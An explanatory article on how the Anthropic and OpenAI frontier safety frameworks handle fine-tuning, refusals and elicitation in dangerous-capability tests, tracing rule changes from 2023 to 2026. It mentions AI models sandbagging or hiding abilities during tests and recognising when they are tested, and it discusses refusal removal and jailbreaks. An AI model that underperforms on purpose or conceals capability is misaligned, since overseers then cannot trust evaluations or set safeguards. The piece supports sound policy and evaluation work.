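# Fine-tuning in the capability tests of frontier AI safety frameworks

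## Capability thresholds, elicitation and the model that is tested

A frontier AI safety framework is a document that states which dangerous abilities a developer of highly capable AI models will test for, and what protections it will add when a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by the evaluation group METR. A California law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

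Nine of the twelve frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. The developer tests a model and decides whether it has reached a threshold. This decision, called the capability verdict, depends on which version of the model the testers use and how hard they try to bring out what it can do.

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained model on chosen examples or rewards. Developers use it to make a model refuse dangerous requests, while testers use it to undo those refusals and sometimes to change the model much further.

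### From a test score to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it can give novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold and uses a science undergraduate as its example of the person helped.

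OpenAI cannot safely test whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon by letting a novice try, so it measures proxies. Its tests cover five stages of making such a weapon, from the first idea through acquiring materials to release, and include questions on how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI has chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the actual capability threshold. OpenAI reports the scores to its internal Safety Advisory Group, which can find that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for slower evidence, such as laboratory studies and the views of outside experts. If the scores stay under their indicative thresholds, the group may end the assessment without asking for more evidence.

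After a verdict of High, OpenAI's main obligations are to protect the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine its behavior) against theft, and to have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model outside the company. Those safeguards might be refusals that withstand jailbreaks (prompts written to get around them), monitoring, or a restriction to trusted customers. The company's leadership decides after receiving the advisory group's recommendation.

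GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development that OpenAI released in October 2026, went through this process. It scored 78.3% on a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, which has an indicative threshold of 80%. The model had refused 9.4% of the questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 85.0%. With that adjustment, the model passed the High mark on three of four tests. OpenAI kept it at High and supplies it only to organizations it approves, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), a news report on OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026).

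GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model at the time, has the same weights as GPT-Rosalind-6. For GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI changed what the model will answer and who may use it, but added no training data and did no new fine-tuning. On the same test, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3%. The same weights therefore produced scores of 63.3%, 78.3% or 85.0%, depending on the configuration and on how the scorer treated refusals, and only 85.0% is above the line.

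### Why a low score is weak evidence

The most obvious way for a capable model to fail a test is to refuse to answer, but it can also fail for more mundane reasons. It may give the right answer in a form that the automatic grader rejects. It may misread the instructions, or stop halfway and leave the rest for a person to finish, with most of its text allowance unused. A bug may cut off the end of the question. Someone with no training in biology could spot any of these problems in the transcript of a biology test, and none of them shows that the model lacks knowledge of biology.

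The model may also lack a tool. Infobae reported that in October 2026 OpenAI corrected a published GPT-6 Astra score on a biology test from 61.6% to 59.2%, because the evaluators had given Astra web search but had tested the comparison models without it.

Elicitation means removing such obstacles through better prompts, tools, extra computation or training, so that a model shows its full ability. Much of this work is routine. The checklist in *model evals for dangerous capabilities* includes giving the model web browsing and a code interpreter, allowing many attempts at a task if a real attacker could also try many times, and reading the transcripts to find and fix spurious failures. Elicitation also includes scaffolding, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory or repeated attempts without changing its weights.

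In an October 2024 entry in its public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. It named chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model reason step by step before it answers, and best-of-N, which takes several answers and keeps the best. Anthropic thought there was little risk that it had seriously underestimated its models.

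A little notation makes the logic clearer. Write S(m, e) for the score of model m under elicitation method e, where a method is any combination of prompt, tools, scaffolding and training. What matters for safety is the best score over all the methods E within reach of a realistic attacker:

C(m) = max S(m, e), for e in E.

Testers try some smaller set of methods T, drawn from E, and obtain

L(m) = max S(m, e), for e in T.

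Since T is part of E, L(m) can never exceed C(m), so a test result is a lower bound on ability. If L(m) reaches the threshold, C(m) has reached it too, but if L(m) falls short, C(m) may be on either side. A verdict of "below the threshold" therefore needs a further argument that the gap between L(m) and C(m) is small. Developers can allow for that gap with a safety margin, a distance between the test result and the threshold that covers missed ability and later gains.

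The gap also tends to grow after the test, because E grows as people keep finding better prompts and scaffolding for models already in use. For this reason, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

The bound fails if the score is too high, which can happen when the answers were in the model's training data. It also covers only the skill tested, not the harm described in the threshold. Answering virology questions well does not show that a model could help someone build a weapon, so somebody still has to judge how far the score predicts that harm.

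Finally, a model may sandbag, meaning that it underperforms because it is being tested. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than its predecessor. Its results on the High-level biology tests had fallen slightly, and in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expressed worry about sandbagging there, though more from a general concern than because of those scores. OpenAI still placed the model at High. The biological thresholds concern what a model is able to do, whereas sandbagging and refusal are matters of propensity, or what it tends to do.

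### The stages of a model

A large language model goes through several stages before the public meets it, and a tester can step in at any of them.

The developer first pretrains the model to predict text, using an enormous collection of it. The pretrained model holds most of the knowledge that later versions draw on, but it is awkward to use. Given a question, it may write more questions instead of an answer. Instruction training then teaches it to answer questions, carry out tasks and use tools, and safety training teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Finally, the developer deploys the model behind filters, which are separate classifiers that block inputs and outputs that look dangerous. In practice, instruction training and safety training often overlap, so there may be no copy of the model that has had all of the first and none of the second.

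Safety training changes a model's weights, but a developer can switch filters off without changing them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why testers should distinguish between the two. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, tested variants of a single checkpoint (a saved state of a model's weights) with different safeguards. One task asked the model to get past the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. With full production safeguards, the model refused every time. With the biological filters off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier OpenAI checkpoints had refused all of them, so the filters had provided nearly all the protection. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request even with the filters off. A "railfree" variant, which had neither kind of biological safeguard,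 refused nothing and scored 69.8%, an ability that testing only the production version would not have revealed.

Two terms for the model versions used in tests recur in this field, and writers use them loosely. A *helpful-only model* is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. A developer can make one by training a separate version without safety training, or by fine-tuning the refusals out of the finished model. A *pre-mitigation model* is an earlier version of the main model, tested before safety training and other safeguards are applied. The METR comparison uses "pre-mitigation" for versions of OpenAI's deep research without defining it.

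"Helpful-only" describes how a model behaves, and "pre-mitigation" describes when in its development it was tested. A model can be both, but a pre-mitigation model may still refuse occasionally because its pretraining data contain many examples of assistants refusing. It will also lack any skills that later training adds, and it may follow instructions badly if it was taken from early in training. A helpful-only model made from the finished product has those later skills. It can still have filters applied to it, which is why *model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends that developers give outside testers both a helpful-only model and access without safeguards that operate during use.

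Testers who don't have a model that answers without refusing can correct the score instead. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its knowledge scores, which assumes that they were about as hard as the others. OpenAI's adjustment for GPT-Rosalind-6 makes the cautious assumption that the model would have got every refused question right. Both methods can work for a quiz, but they help little when a model refuses at the second step of a fifty-step task, because nobody can tell how it would have done on the remaining steps.

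The term "base model" causes confusion because some writers use it for a pretrained model and others for any model from which another has been made, even a finished, safety-trained assistant. From here on, *pretrained model* means a model trained only on its main training data, and *original model* means the one that received a capability verdict and from which others are made. A *derivative* is a model made from the original model, by fine-tuning or by other means such as compression.

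### Three kinds of fine-tuning

When a developer reports that it fine-tuned a model for a capability test, it may have done any of three quite different things.

Fine-tuning may have trained the model to stop refusing. The training examples show the model complying with requests that it would otherwise decline, and they need not contain any dangerous knowledge. The aim is to stop the refusals without changing the model's knowledge.

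The model may have been fine-tuned to follow instructions and use tools. This training teaches it to keep to the required format, run commands and read the results, check its work and continue until the task is finished. Most tests of a pretrained model or an early checkpoint are uninformative without it. A finished product has usually had a lot of this training already, though perhaps not with the tools used in the test.

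The developer may instead have trained the model to be better at the hazardous subject itself, for example on solved virology problems or records of laboratory work. This can add knowledge and skill the model lacked. The *model evals for dangerous capabilities* checklist classes training on tasks similar to those in the test as "bonus".

| Kind of fine-tuning | What the training examples show | What it changes | What a low score afterwards leaves open |
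|---|---|---|---|
| To remove refusals | Compliance with requests the model would decline | Willingness | Clumsiness with the task or its tools; gains from training in the subject |
| To teach instruction following and tool use | Tasks carried through in the right format, with tools | Ability to apply what it knows | Refusals, if they remain; gains from training in the subject |
| To raise skill in the hazardous domain | Solved problems from the subject | Knowledge and skill | Gains from better data, more training or better methods |

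Removing a model's refusals and teaching it to use tools mostly uncover ability that is already in the weights, but training it in the subject may create new ability. The boundary is not sharp, since a few dozen worked examples may only bring out what the model learned in pretraining, while a hundred thousand may teach it something new. The distinction still affects which attackers a test result covers. If a model stays below the biological threshold after testers have removed its refusals and taught it to use the tools, the result is decent evidence about what a thief could do by running the stolen weights more or less as they are. It is much weaker evidence about what a group could do with the same weights, a collection of laboratory data and a month to train the model on it.

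The frameworks treat the three kinds differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which the company replaced in February 2026, set a minimum of basic fine-tuning for instruction following, tool use and low refusal rates, and asked only that testers consider what further fine-tuning might add. OpenAI asks for a test version that hardly ever refuses, and gives fine-tuning as an example of what to add if it plans to release the weights. Both frameworks start from what an attacker could do, which depends on access. Someone who holds the weights can do all three kinds of fine-tuning, while a customer who can only send prompts can do none.

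Even after a serious attempt at the third kind, L(m) is still a lower bound. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives some mundane reasons why fine-tuning may fail to bring out what a model can do. Testers usually train on human demonstrations, and the model might do better with a strategy that no human would use. The method may also need more examples than the testers have.

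## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic has changed its rule on elicitation twice. In September 2023, it counted anything a model could do after a modest amount of further fine-tuning as one of the model's abilities. From October 2024 to February 2026, it set a minimum amount of fine-tuning for its tests and asked testers to consider more. Later versions of the policy contain neither provision, and Anthropic now decides how hard to try.

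### Version 1.0: fine-tuning as part of the threshold

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would be ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help.

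Anthropic's policy also placed a model at ASL-3 if it could reach either of those levels after extra work costing less than 1% of its total training cost. That work could include the best elicitation techniques Anthropic knew of, and it listed fine-tuning first, before scaffolding, tool use and prompt engineering.

In the notation introduced earlier, C(m) is the best score over the set E of methods within reach of a realistic attacker. Version 1.0 in effect gave E a price limit. If K(m) is what it cost to train model m, then

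C(m) = max S(m, e), for every known method e that costs less than 0.01 × K(m).

For a model that cost $100 million, the limit was $1 million, which would pay for a lot of fine-tuning, including training in the hazardous subject itself. The figure gave outsiders a definite standard to hold the company to. But it tied the attacker's assumed budget to the developer's training cost. The rule allowed for $100,000 of extra work on a stolen model that cost $10 million to train, and $10 million on one that cost $1 billion, though a terrorist group would have the same amount of money in either case.

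Under this definition, a model's refusals did not affect its level. Anyone with the weights could almost certainly fine-tune the refusals away for less than 1% of the training cost. Besides, a model counted as ASL-3 if it was dangerous at any stage of its training, including before it had learned to refuse. Anthropic wanted the level to describe the model's "underlying knowledge and abilities". Experts would test the safeguards separately by attacking the model as deployed, with its safety training and misuse detection in place.

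The testing rules followed from the definition. Anthropic expected that serious tests would probably need fine-tuning, and it promised to use something close to its best elicitation techniques to avoid underestimating what a thief could get out of stolen weights. It also accepted that it had to try to prevent a model's refusals from hiding its abilities. Because it might have to test large models partway through training, before the later fine-tuning stages, it committed to fine-tuning those unfinished versions for the tests.

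Anthropic also acknowledged that nobody can yet determine the upper limit of what a model can do, and it added a safety margin. It measured the margin in effective compute, roughly the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. It aimed to design tests that would give a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level, and to test after each fourfold increase. A model that just missed the warning could therefore grow fourfold before its next test and still be below the dangerous level. If Anthropic later found that it had under-elicited a model already in use, and that the model could pass the tests, it would stop supplying the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

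The most demanding instructions on fine-tuning were in an appendix on autonomy. Testers were to train the model in general computer use, on tasks similar but not identical to those in the test. They were also to train it to be as helpful as possible, so that it would not refuse. These instructions cover all three kinds of fine-tuning described earlier: removing refusals, teaching tool use and raising skill in the domain.

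Anthropic gave five sample tasks, each of which would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. One was to build a worm that spreads across a small network, and another was to fine-tune an openly available language model so that it insults anyone who asks for its birthday. The model being tested passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of ten tries, each using up to about $1,000 of computation. A model that succeeds on 10% of its attempts would pass a task about 65% of the time, since 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65. Anthropic set the bar this low because it thought a 10% success rate could probably be raised a lot with little effort. The model reached the warning level if it passed half of the tasks. A person would also read the transcripts, looking for failures that better scaffolding or training might fix.

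The 1% rule applied to both autonomy and biology, but Anthropic specified what the training should contain only for autonomy. Its appendix on misuse explained how the company would identify the most serious threats and decide which abilities would make them worse. The tests were still in development, and the appendix had no instructions on training a model for them.

### The first year

On October 15, 2024, Anthropic replaced version 1.0 and published a review of how well it had followed that version. It listed four shortfalls, mostly in the quality of its testing. One was that some evaluations lacked chain-of-thought prompting or best-of-N sampling, which Anthropic thought posed little risk. It had disclosed these gaps in an internal report and had begun to track them systematically.

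Both techniques take little compute, and neither needs any training. Best-of-N can make a large difference when someone can recognize a right answer. For example, a model that solves a problem on one attempt in five will solve it at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time. In the review, Anthropic didn't name the evaluations or give scores with and without the missing techniques, so an outsider cannot check its view that the risk was low. That view may have been correct, but Anthropic left out two of the most basic techniques after promising to use something close to its best.

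The sixfold margin had not worked as planned either. In one domain, Anthropic had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the margin. It could not predict a margin with any confidence using its methods, so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts. It had also finished its latest round of tests three days late because its teams were still improving their elicitation. The delay led Anthropic to lengthen the interval between rounds from three months to six, to avoid rushed work.

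### The elicitation clause in versions 2.0 to 2.2

In version 2.0, Anthropic dropped both the 1% rule and the sixfold margin. It explained in a changelog, reprinted in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), that specific methods can go out of date as research advances and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a margin should be. Anthropic replaced the two rules with more general requirements to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries" and to estimate informally how much further work would raise the scores. Fine-tuning thus moved from the definition of a dangerous model to the method for testing one.

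Anthropic introduced the new wording in section 3.2 of version 2.0 and kept it in version 2.1 (March 2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). To keep a model under its existing safeguards, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold without surprising advances in "widely accessible" techniques for improving finished models. These were techniques available to a moderately resourced group without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. Anthropic also left some headroom for models that somebody might later modify or steal.

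Anthropic had to satisfy four criteria, including elicitation. The four sentences of the elicitation criterion differ in how much they commit the company to.

| What section 3.2 asked for | Verb | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| A demonstration that researchers, with enough resources "to extrapolate to realistic attackers", cannot get sufficiently useful results from the model | "Demonstrate" | Who the attackers are, how much effort is enough, and what counts as useful |
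| The assumption that jailbreaks and weight theft can happen, and therefore tests on models without safety mechanisms such as harmlessness training | "should" | Which stage of training the test model comes from |
| Attention to the gains an attacker could get from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting | "will also consider" | Whether anybody has to try them |
| Basic fine-tuning for instruction following, tool use and low refusal rates | "will perform", as a minimum | What "basic" means, and how low refusals must go |

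The minimum requirement, basic fine-tuning, is the firmest part, because anyone with access to the test records could have checked whether Anthropic had done it. For a finished commercial model, the main work remaining was to reduce refusals. The minimum does not include training in the hazardous subject, although Anthropic had asked for such training in its 2023 appendix on autonomy.

The requirement to test without safety mechanisms was stronger than the word "should" suggests. The sentence is in a list of criteria that Anthropic said it would need to satisfy, and a team that ignored it would still have had to minimize refusals. A helpful-only model would meet both requirements.

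The sentence on attackers' fine-tuning is much weaker, since a team had to consider the gain but not measure it. A team could have satisfied it by fine-tuning the model on virology and reporting the new score, or by writing a paragraph explaining why fine-tuning would probably add little.

The looser reading fits the text better. Under the clause, researchers get enough resources to *extrapolate* to realistic attackers, and people extrapolate from a smaller effort to a larger one. Anthropic could therefore try less hard than an attacker would, as long as it justified the extrapolation. The argument for a stricter reading is that Anthropic had to demonstrate that researchers could not get useful results, and in the changelog it described this as matching the efforts of adversaries. If adversaries would fine-tune the model on virology, matching them would mean doing the same.

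How much this matters depends on the attacker. Version 2.2 had two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One of them, CBRN-3, concerned significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. Anthropic's worry there was that many users would get access to an unguarded model, and in the changelog entry for version 2.2 it judged that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft. People who use a jailbreak don't retrain the model, so a test on a helpful-only model with good prompts and tools comes fairly close to what they could do.

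CBRN-4, the higher threshold, concerned substantial help to moderately resourced state programs with expert teams. Such a program might well fine-tune stolen weights on its own laboratory data, a possibility that Anthropic only has to "consider" under the policy.

Anthropic later reported that it had activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025. Under version 2.2, a model with those safeguards also needed a follow-up assessment against the next thresholds, by the same procedure. CBRN-3 no longer affected which safeguards such a model needed, so the open question was whether it had reached CBRN-4, the higher threshold, for which the clause was least demanding.

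Other parts of section 3 made up for some of this. Anthropic had to check that low scores came from the model's lack of ability rather than a fault in the test. It also had to make an informal forecast of how much scores would rise from further training and elicitation before the next round of testing. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it, even if there was no evidence that the model was close.

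But Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, would decide whether the case was good enough. They would take comments from inside and outside the company, and share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of Anthropic's governing bodies, before going ahead with a release. A case with little analysis of what attackers might gain from fine-tuning would have failed only if those two people found the analysis inadequate.

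### The 2026 rewrite

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic also commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the dangers of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them.

Anthropic has removed the old section on capability assessment, including its elicitation clause. In each Risk Report, it must document its capability evaluations and their results for every model the report covers. On how hard to test, it promises only "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk, and gives capability evaluations as an example of how to do so. The sections containing these commitments don't specify whether testers should use a helpful-only model, or whether they should fine-tune at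 all.

The policy still mentions attackers who retrain a model, in its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic thinks that a developer whose model could help produce novel chemical or biological weapons should make a strong argument about several routes to catastrophe, including the use of stolen or modified weights. A developer can't make that argument properly with scores from a model that refuses, or without some idea of what retraining would add. The argument therefore requires elicitation, though the policy sets no minimum for it. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. At this threshold, it plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to them.

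Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026 without restoring the clause. In April it clarified its threshold for automated AI research and gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. In July it revised the research threshold again and changed some rules on what the reports cover and who sees them in full. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, keeps the wording of the promise of "significant effort".

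The May 2026 revision matters more for fine-tuning. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and a model now crosses it if it can fill the place of a world-leading specialist on a well-resourced team that lacks one. Anthropic's example is a program with millions of dollars and the support of people with recent PhDs from top international programs. Such a team could afford to fine-tune a model and would probably know what to train it on. Anthropic now describes more exactly an attacker capable of domain fine-tuning, but its policy no longer has any rule about testing for such fine-tuning.

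Anthropic explained the rewrite by arguing that governments had moved slowly and that one company could not meet the strictest safeguards alone. Its explanation did not discuss elicitation. In the policy itself, Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

Anthropic also said that its capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, which is relevant to elicitation. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low, but passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported an extensive laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available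 by the time they finish.

That partly explains why Anthropic might have stopped caring about the clause. Elicitation rules matter most when a model scores low and testers might have drawn out more capability. Once a model passes the tests and the developer applies the safeguards, further elicitation won't change the decision at that threshold, but it could at the next one. To find that a model is below the threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic needs an argument that its testers haven't missed much of the model's capability, just as it did for simpler weapons in 2024.

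A better defense of the omission is that detailed rules quickly become outdated. Anthropic kept the 1% rule for only thirteen months. In version 3.0, it says that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that it prefers to describe the argument a developer should make. This is a fair reason to avoid prescribing particular tests or budgets. It is a weaker reason to drop the old minimum, which was general enough to last through three versions, because refusals can still hide a model's abilities as they could in 2023.

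Critics concentrated on the loss of a bigger commitment. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and described flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle. The complaint also applies to the elicitation clause, though that was a much smaller promise than the pause. People outside the company could once expect a yes or no answer about whether Anthropic had done the basic fine-tuning, but now the question is whether its effort was significant, which is a matter of opinion.

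In exchange, Anthropic offers outside review. Under version 3, reviewers with access to an almost complete Risk Report publicly assess the rigor of its analysis. Anthropic commits to choosing reviewers who know how evaluations of dangerous capabilities can mislead. A capable reviewer could catch poor elicitation that a team following the old clause to the letter would have missed. But the policy requires this review only in some cases, such as when a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. Since April 2026, it also requires a review when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one.

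### What Anthropic tested in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, when version 2.2 of the policy was still in force. The model's system card (the report on abilities and safety tests that Anthropic publishes with a new model) describes a check on the dangerous-capability tests, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, search a random sample of 1,000 test transcripts for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and unhelpful answers. The transcripts came from four versions of Opus 4.6: two snapshots from partway through training, the final snapshot, and a helpful-only version.

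Anthropic had therefore tested a version trained not to refuse, as the clause required. Testing several versions also helps because, if an unfinished snapshot does better than the final model on a dangerous task, later training may have hidden the ability without removing it. None of the four versions is described as having had extra training in biology or another hazardous subject. On this evidence, Anthropic met the binding minimum for Opus 4.6 and left domain fine-tuning as something to consider.

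The transcript check is better at finding refusals than at finding sandbagging. Readers can easily recognize a refusal, but they can't tell a deliberate wrong answer from a real mistake unless something in the model's reasoning reveals the intention. Anthropic anticipated this problem in 2023, when it wrote in version 1.0 of the policy that a future model might be aware enough to conceal its abilities under some kinds of testing.

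Formal tests were already becoming less conclusive for AI research capabilities. Version 2.2 had a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would reach if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like.

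The corresponding threshold in version 3.4 depends less on test scores. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automation. For the second condition, Anthropic looks for progress at twice the usual rate. For example, if the "effective scaleup" of AI is normally ninefold a year, doubling the rate would make it 81-fold, equal to two normal years of progress.

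Measuring progress directly avoids part of the elicitation problem. Anthropic's researchers have strong reason to get as much work as they can out of the models they use, so they are less likely to miss an ability than a team that sets up a test in a few weeks. However, a measured acceleration is evidence that the change has already begun. To act earlier, Anthropic has to rely on a forecast, which the policy also allows.

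Anthropic still uses helpful-only models under version 3, though the policy doesn't require it to. The system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a test of whether the model could run a harmful influence campaign by itself. The fully trained model refused, so its result doesn't show whether it was capable of running one. The helpful-only version remained well below the ability needed for an autonomous operation, which is evidence of a limit on the model's capability. Influence campaigns are not among the four thresholds in version 3.4, so Anthropic was more careful here than its policy required. It could test its next model without a helpful-only version and still comply.

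Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, presents the two as configurations of a single model. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the card on the forum LessWrong, those safeguards are classifiers placed on top of the same model. A biology score from Mythos therefore also applies to Fable's weights. The model is not helpful-only even without the classifiers, though, so a low score from Mythos could still reflect refusals.

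## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's promises about fine-tuning have also weakened since 2023. In the first version of its framework, the company said it would test models that it had fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse. Since April 2025, it has asked for tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses, and it mentions further fine-tuning only as an example of what to do when it plans to release a model's weights.

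### The 2023 beta

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and models acting autonomously. OpenAI would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in every category. It would run the same tests on a version without safeguards, for a pre-mitigation score, and on a version with safeguards, for a post-mitigation score.

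OpenAI used the pre-mitigation and post-mitigation scores for different decisions. If a model's pre-mitigation score was high, OpenAI had to strengthen its security so that nobody could get around the safeguards by stealing the model. It could release a model only if the post-mitigation score was medium or lower, and continue developing it only if that score was high or lower. OpenAI could therefore still release a model that was dangerous without safeguards if the safeguards brought its post-mitigation score down to medium.

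OpenAI promised to include fine-tuning in its pre-mitigation testing, which was meant to measure the "worst known case" in each category, meaning a model specifically tailored to that danger. It would test base models with well-designed prompts, as well as "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector without any mitigations in place". OpenAI explained that fine-tuning or other work specific to one subject may bring out more of a model's ability in that subject.

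Removing refusals would not have been enough to keep this promise. A version designed for a particular misuse presumably has training in that subject, such as virology or hacking, whereas a single helpful-only model could serve for every category. The promise covered all four categories, whether or not outsiders would ever hold the weights, while Anthropic's policy at the time described such training only for its autonomy tests. But Anthropic had set a budget of 1% of the training cost, and OpenAI gave no figure for the amount of training or data, so even a very small training run might have satisfied OpenAI's wording.

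OpenAI also planned to test before, during and after training, and whenever effective compute had more than doubled. In one of its example scenarios, staff discover a much better prompting technique and update their forecasts, which now show a model reaching critical cyber risk within six months. OpenAI then can't continue training that model until it has mitigations that would keep the post-mitigation score at high or below. Better elicitation alone creates this obligation, since the model itself hasn't changed.

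### Why OpenAI dropped the second score

OpenAI dropped the pair of scores in version 2 of the framework, published in April 2025. In the changelog, OpenAI called rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach", without explaining the flaw.

The main problem is that a capability test contains a fixed set of questions, and an attacker can word them differently. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 dangerous questions correctly before safety training and 5 afterwards. The lower score shows that the model now refuses most of those questions as the testers worded them. An attacker who finds a jailbreak that works on all of them may get 70 correct answers again, and the score of 5 doesn't measure how hard such a jailbreak is to find.

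Some safeguards don't affect the score. In the beta, OpenAI suggested that restricting a model to trusted customers might be an effective mitigation, but this restriction wouldn't change the model's answers to test questions. A one-off test also can't show whether monitoring would catch a customer who asks suspicious questions for a week.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how little a safeguarded model's score can reveal about its capabilities. With its ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, a program demonstrating that an attacker could use a security flaw. In Daybreak Blue, a configuration for approved security work, it completed 92%.

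In version 2, OpenAI assesses a model's capabilities and safeguards separately. It tests what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. If the model has reached a threshold, OpenAI then examines each safeguard with a method suited to it. For example, experts might try to jailbreak the refusals or check whether a banned user can open new accounts.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, called the old approach to misuse mitigations "deeply confused" and considered the problem fixed. It was less positive about the new sections on safeguards, because OpenAI doesn't state how sure it must be that a safeguard works.

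### The elicitation rule in version 2

OpenAI's rule on elicitation is in section 3.1 of version 2. The tests are meant to estimate how much a determined attacker could get out of the model OpenAI plans to deploy, with the type of attacker depending on the threshold. Testers therefore use the model's most capable settings, a version with a negligible rate of safety refusals, and the best scaffolding available at the time.

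The settings matter because users of many models can choose how long the model reasons, and a serious attacker would pay for the longest option. OpenAI is most precise about refusals, requiring a negligible rate on the dangerous-capability tests themselves. Anyone with the test records could check this by counting refusals. OpenAI notes that meeting this requirement may require a separate variant of the model, in practice a helpful-only one.

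Section 3.1 of the framework mentions fine-tuning only where it says that testers should tailor their methods to the level of access OpenAI expects people to have, "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released". OpenAI did such fine-tuning in 2025 before it released gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models. For a closed model, the section contains no instruction to fine-tune beyond what is needed to stop the model from refusing requests.

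| | Beta (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of effort | The "worst known case" in each category | Everything the assumed adversary could extract |
| Refusals | A version without any mitigations | A version with negligible refusals on the tests |
| Prompts and software | Tailored prompts | Most capable settings and best available scaffolding |
| Fine-tuning for a particular misuse | Promised for every category | An example of what to add if OpenAI will release the weights |
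| Checking the safeguards | The same capability tests again | A separate assessment of each safeguard |

The assumed adversary depends on the threshold. For High in biology, it is a novice with a basic technical background, who is unlikely to plan a training run on virology data. For Critical, it may be an expert who wants to develop a highly dangerous new agent and might know exactly what data to use. Domain fine-tuning therefore becomes more relevant at the higher threshold, as in Anthropic's policy. But OpenAI's example concerns the adversary's access to the weights, and testers can't use it to determine how skilled at training models they should assume the adversary is.

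### Steven Adler's criticism

When version 2 appeared, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that the company had dropped its requirement to test fine-tuned models. He pointed out that OpenAI had left this out of its list of changes.

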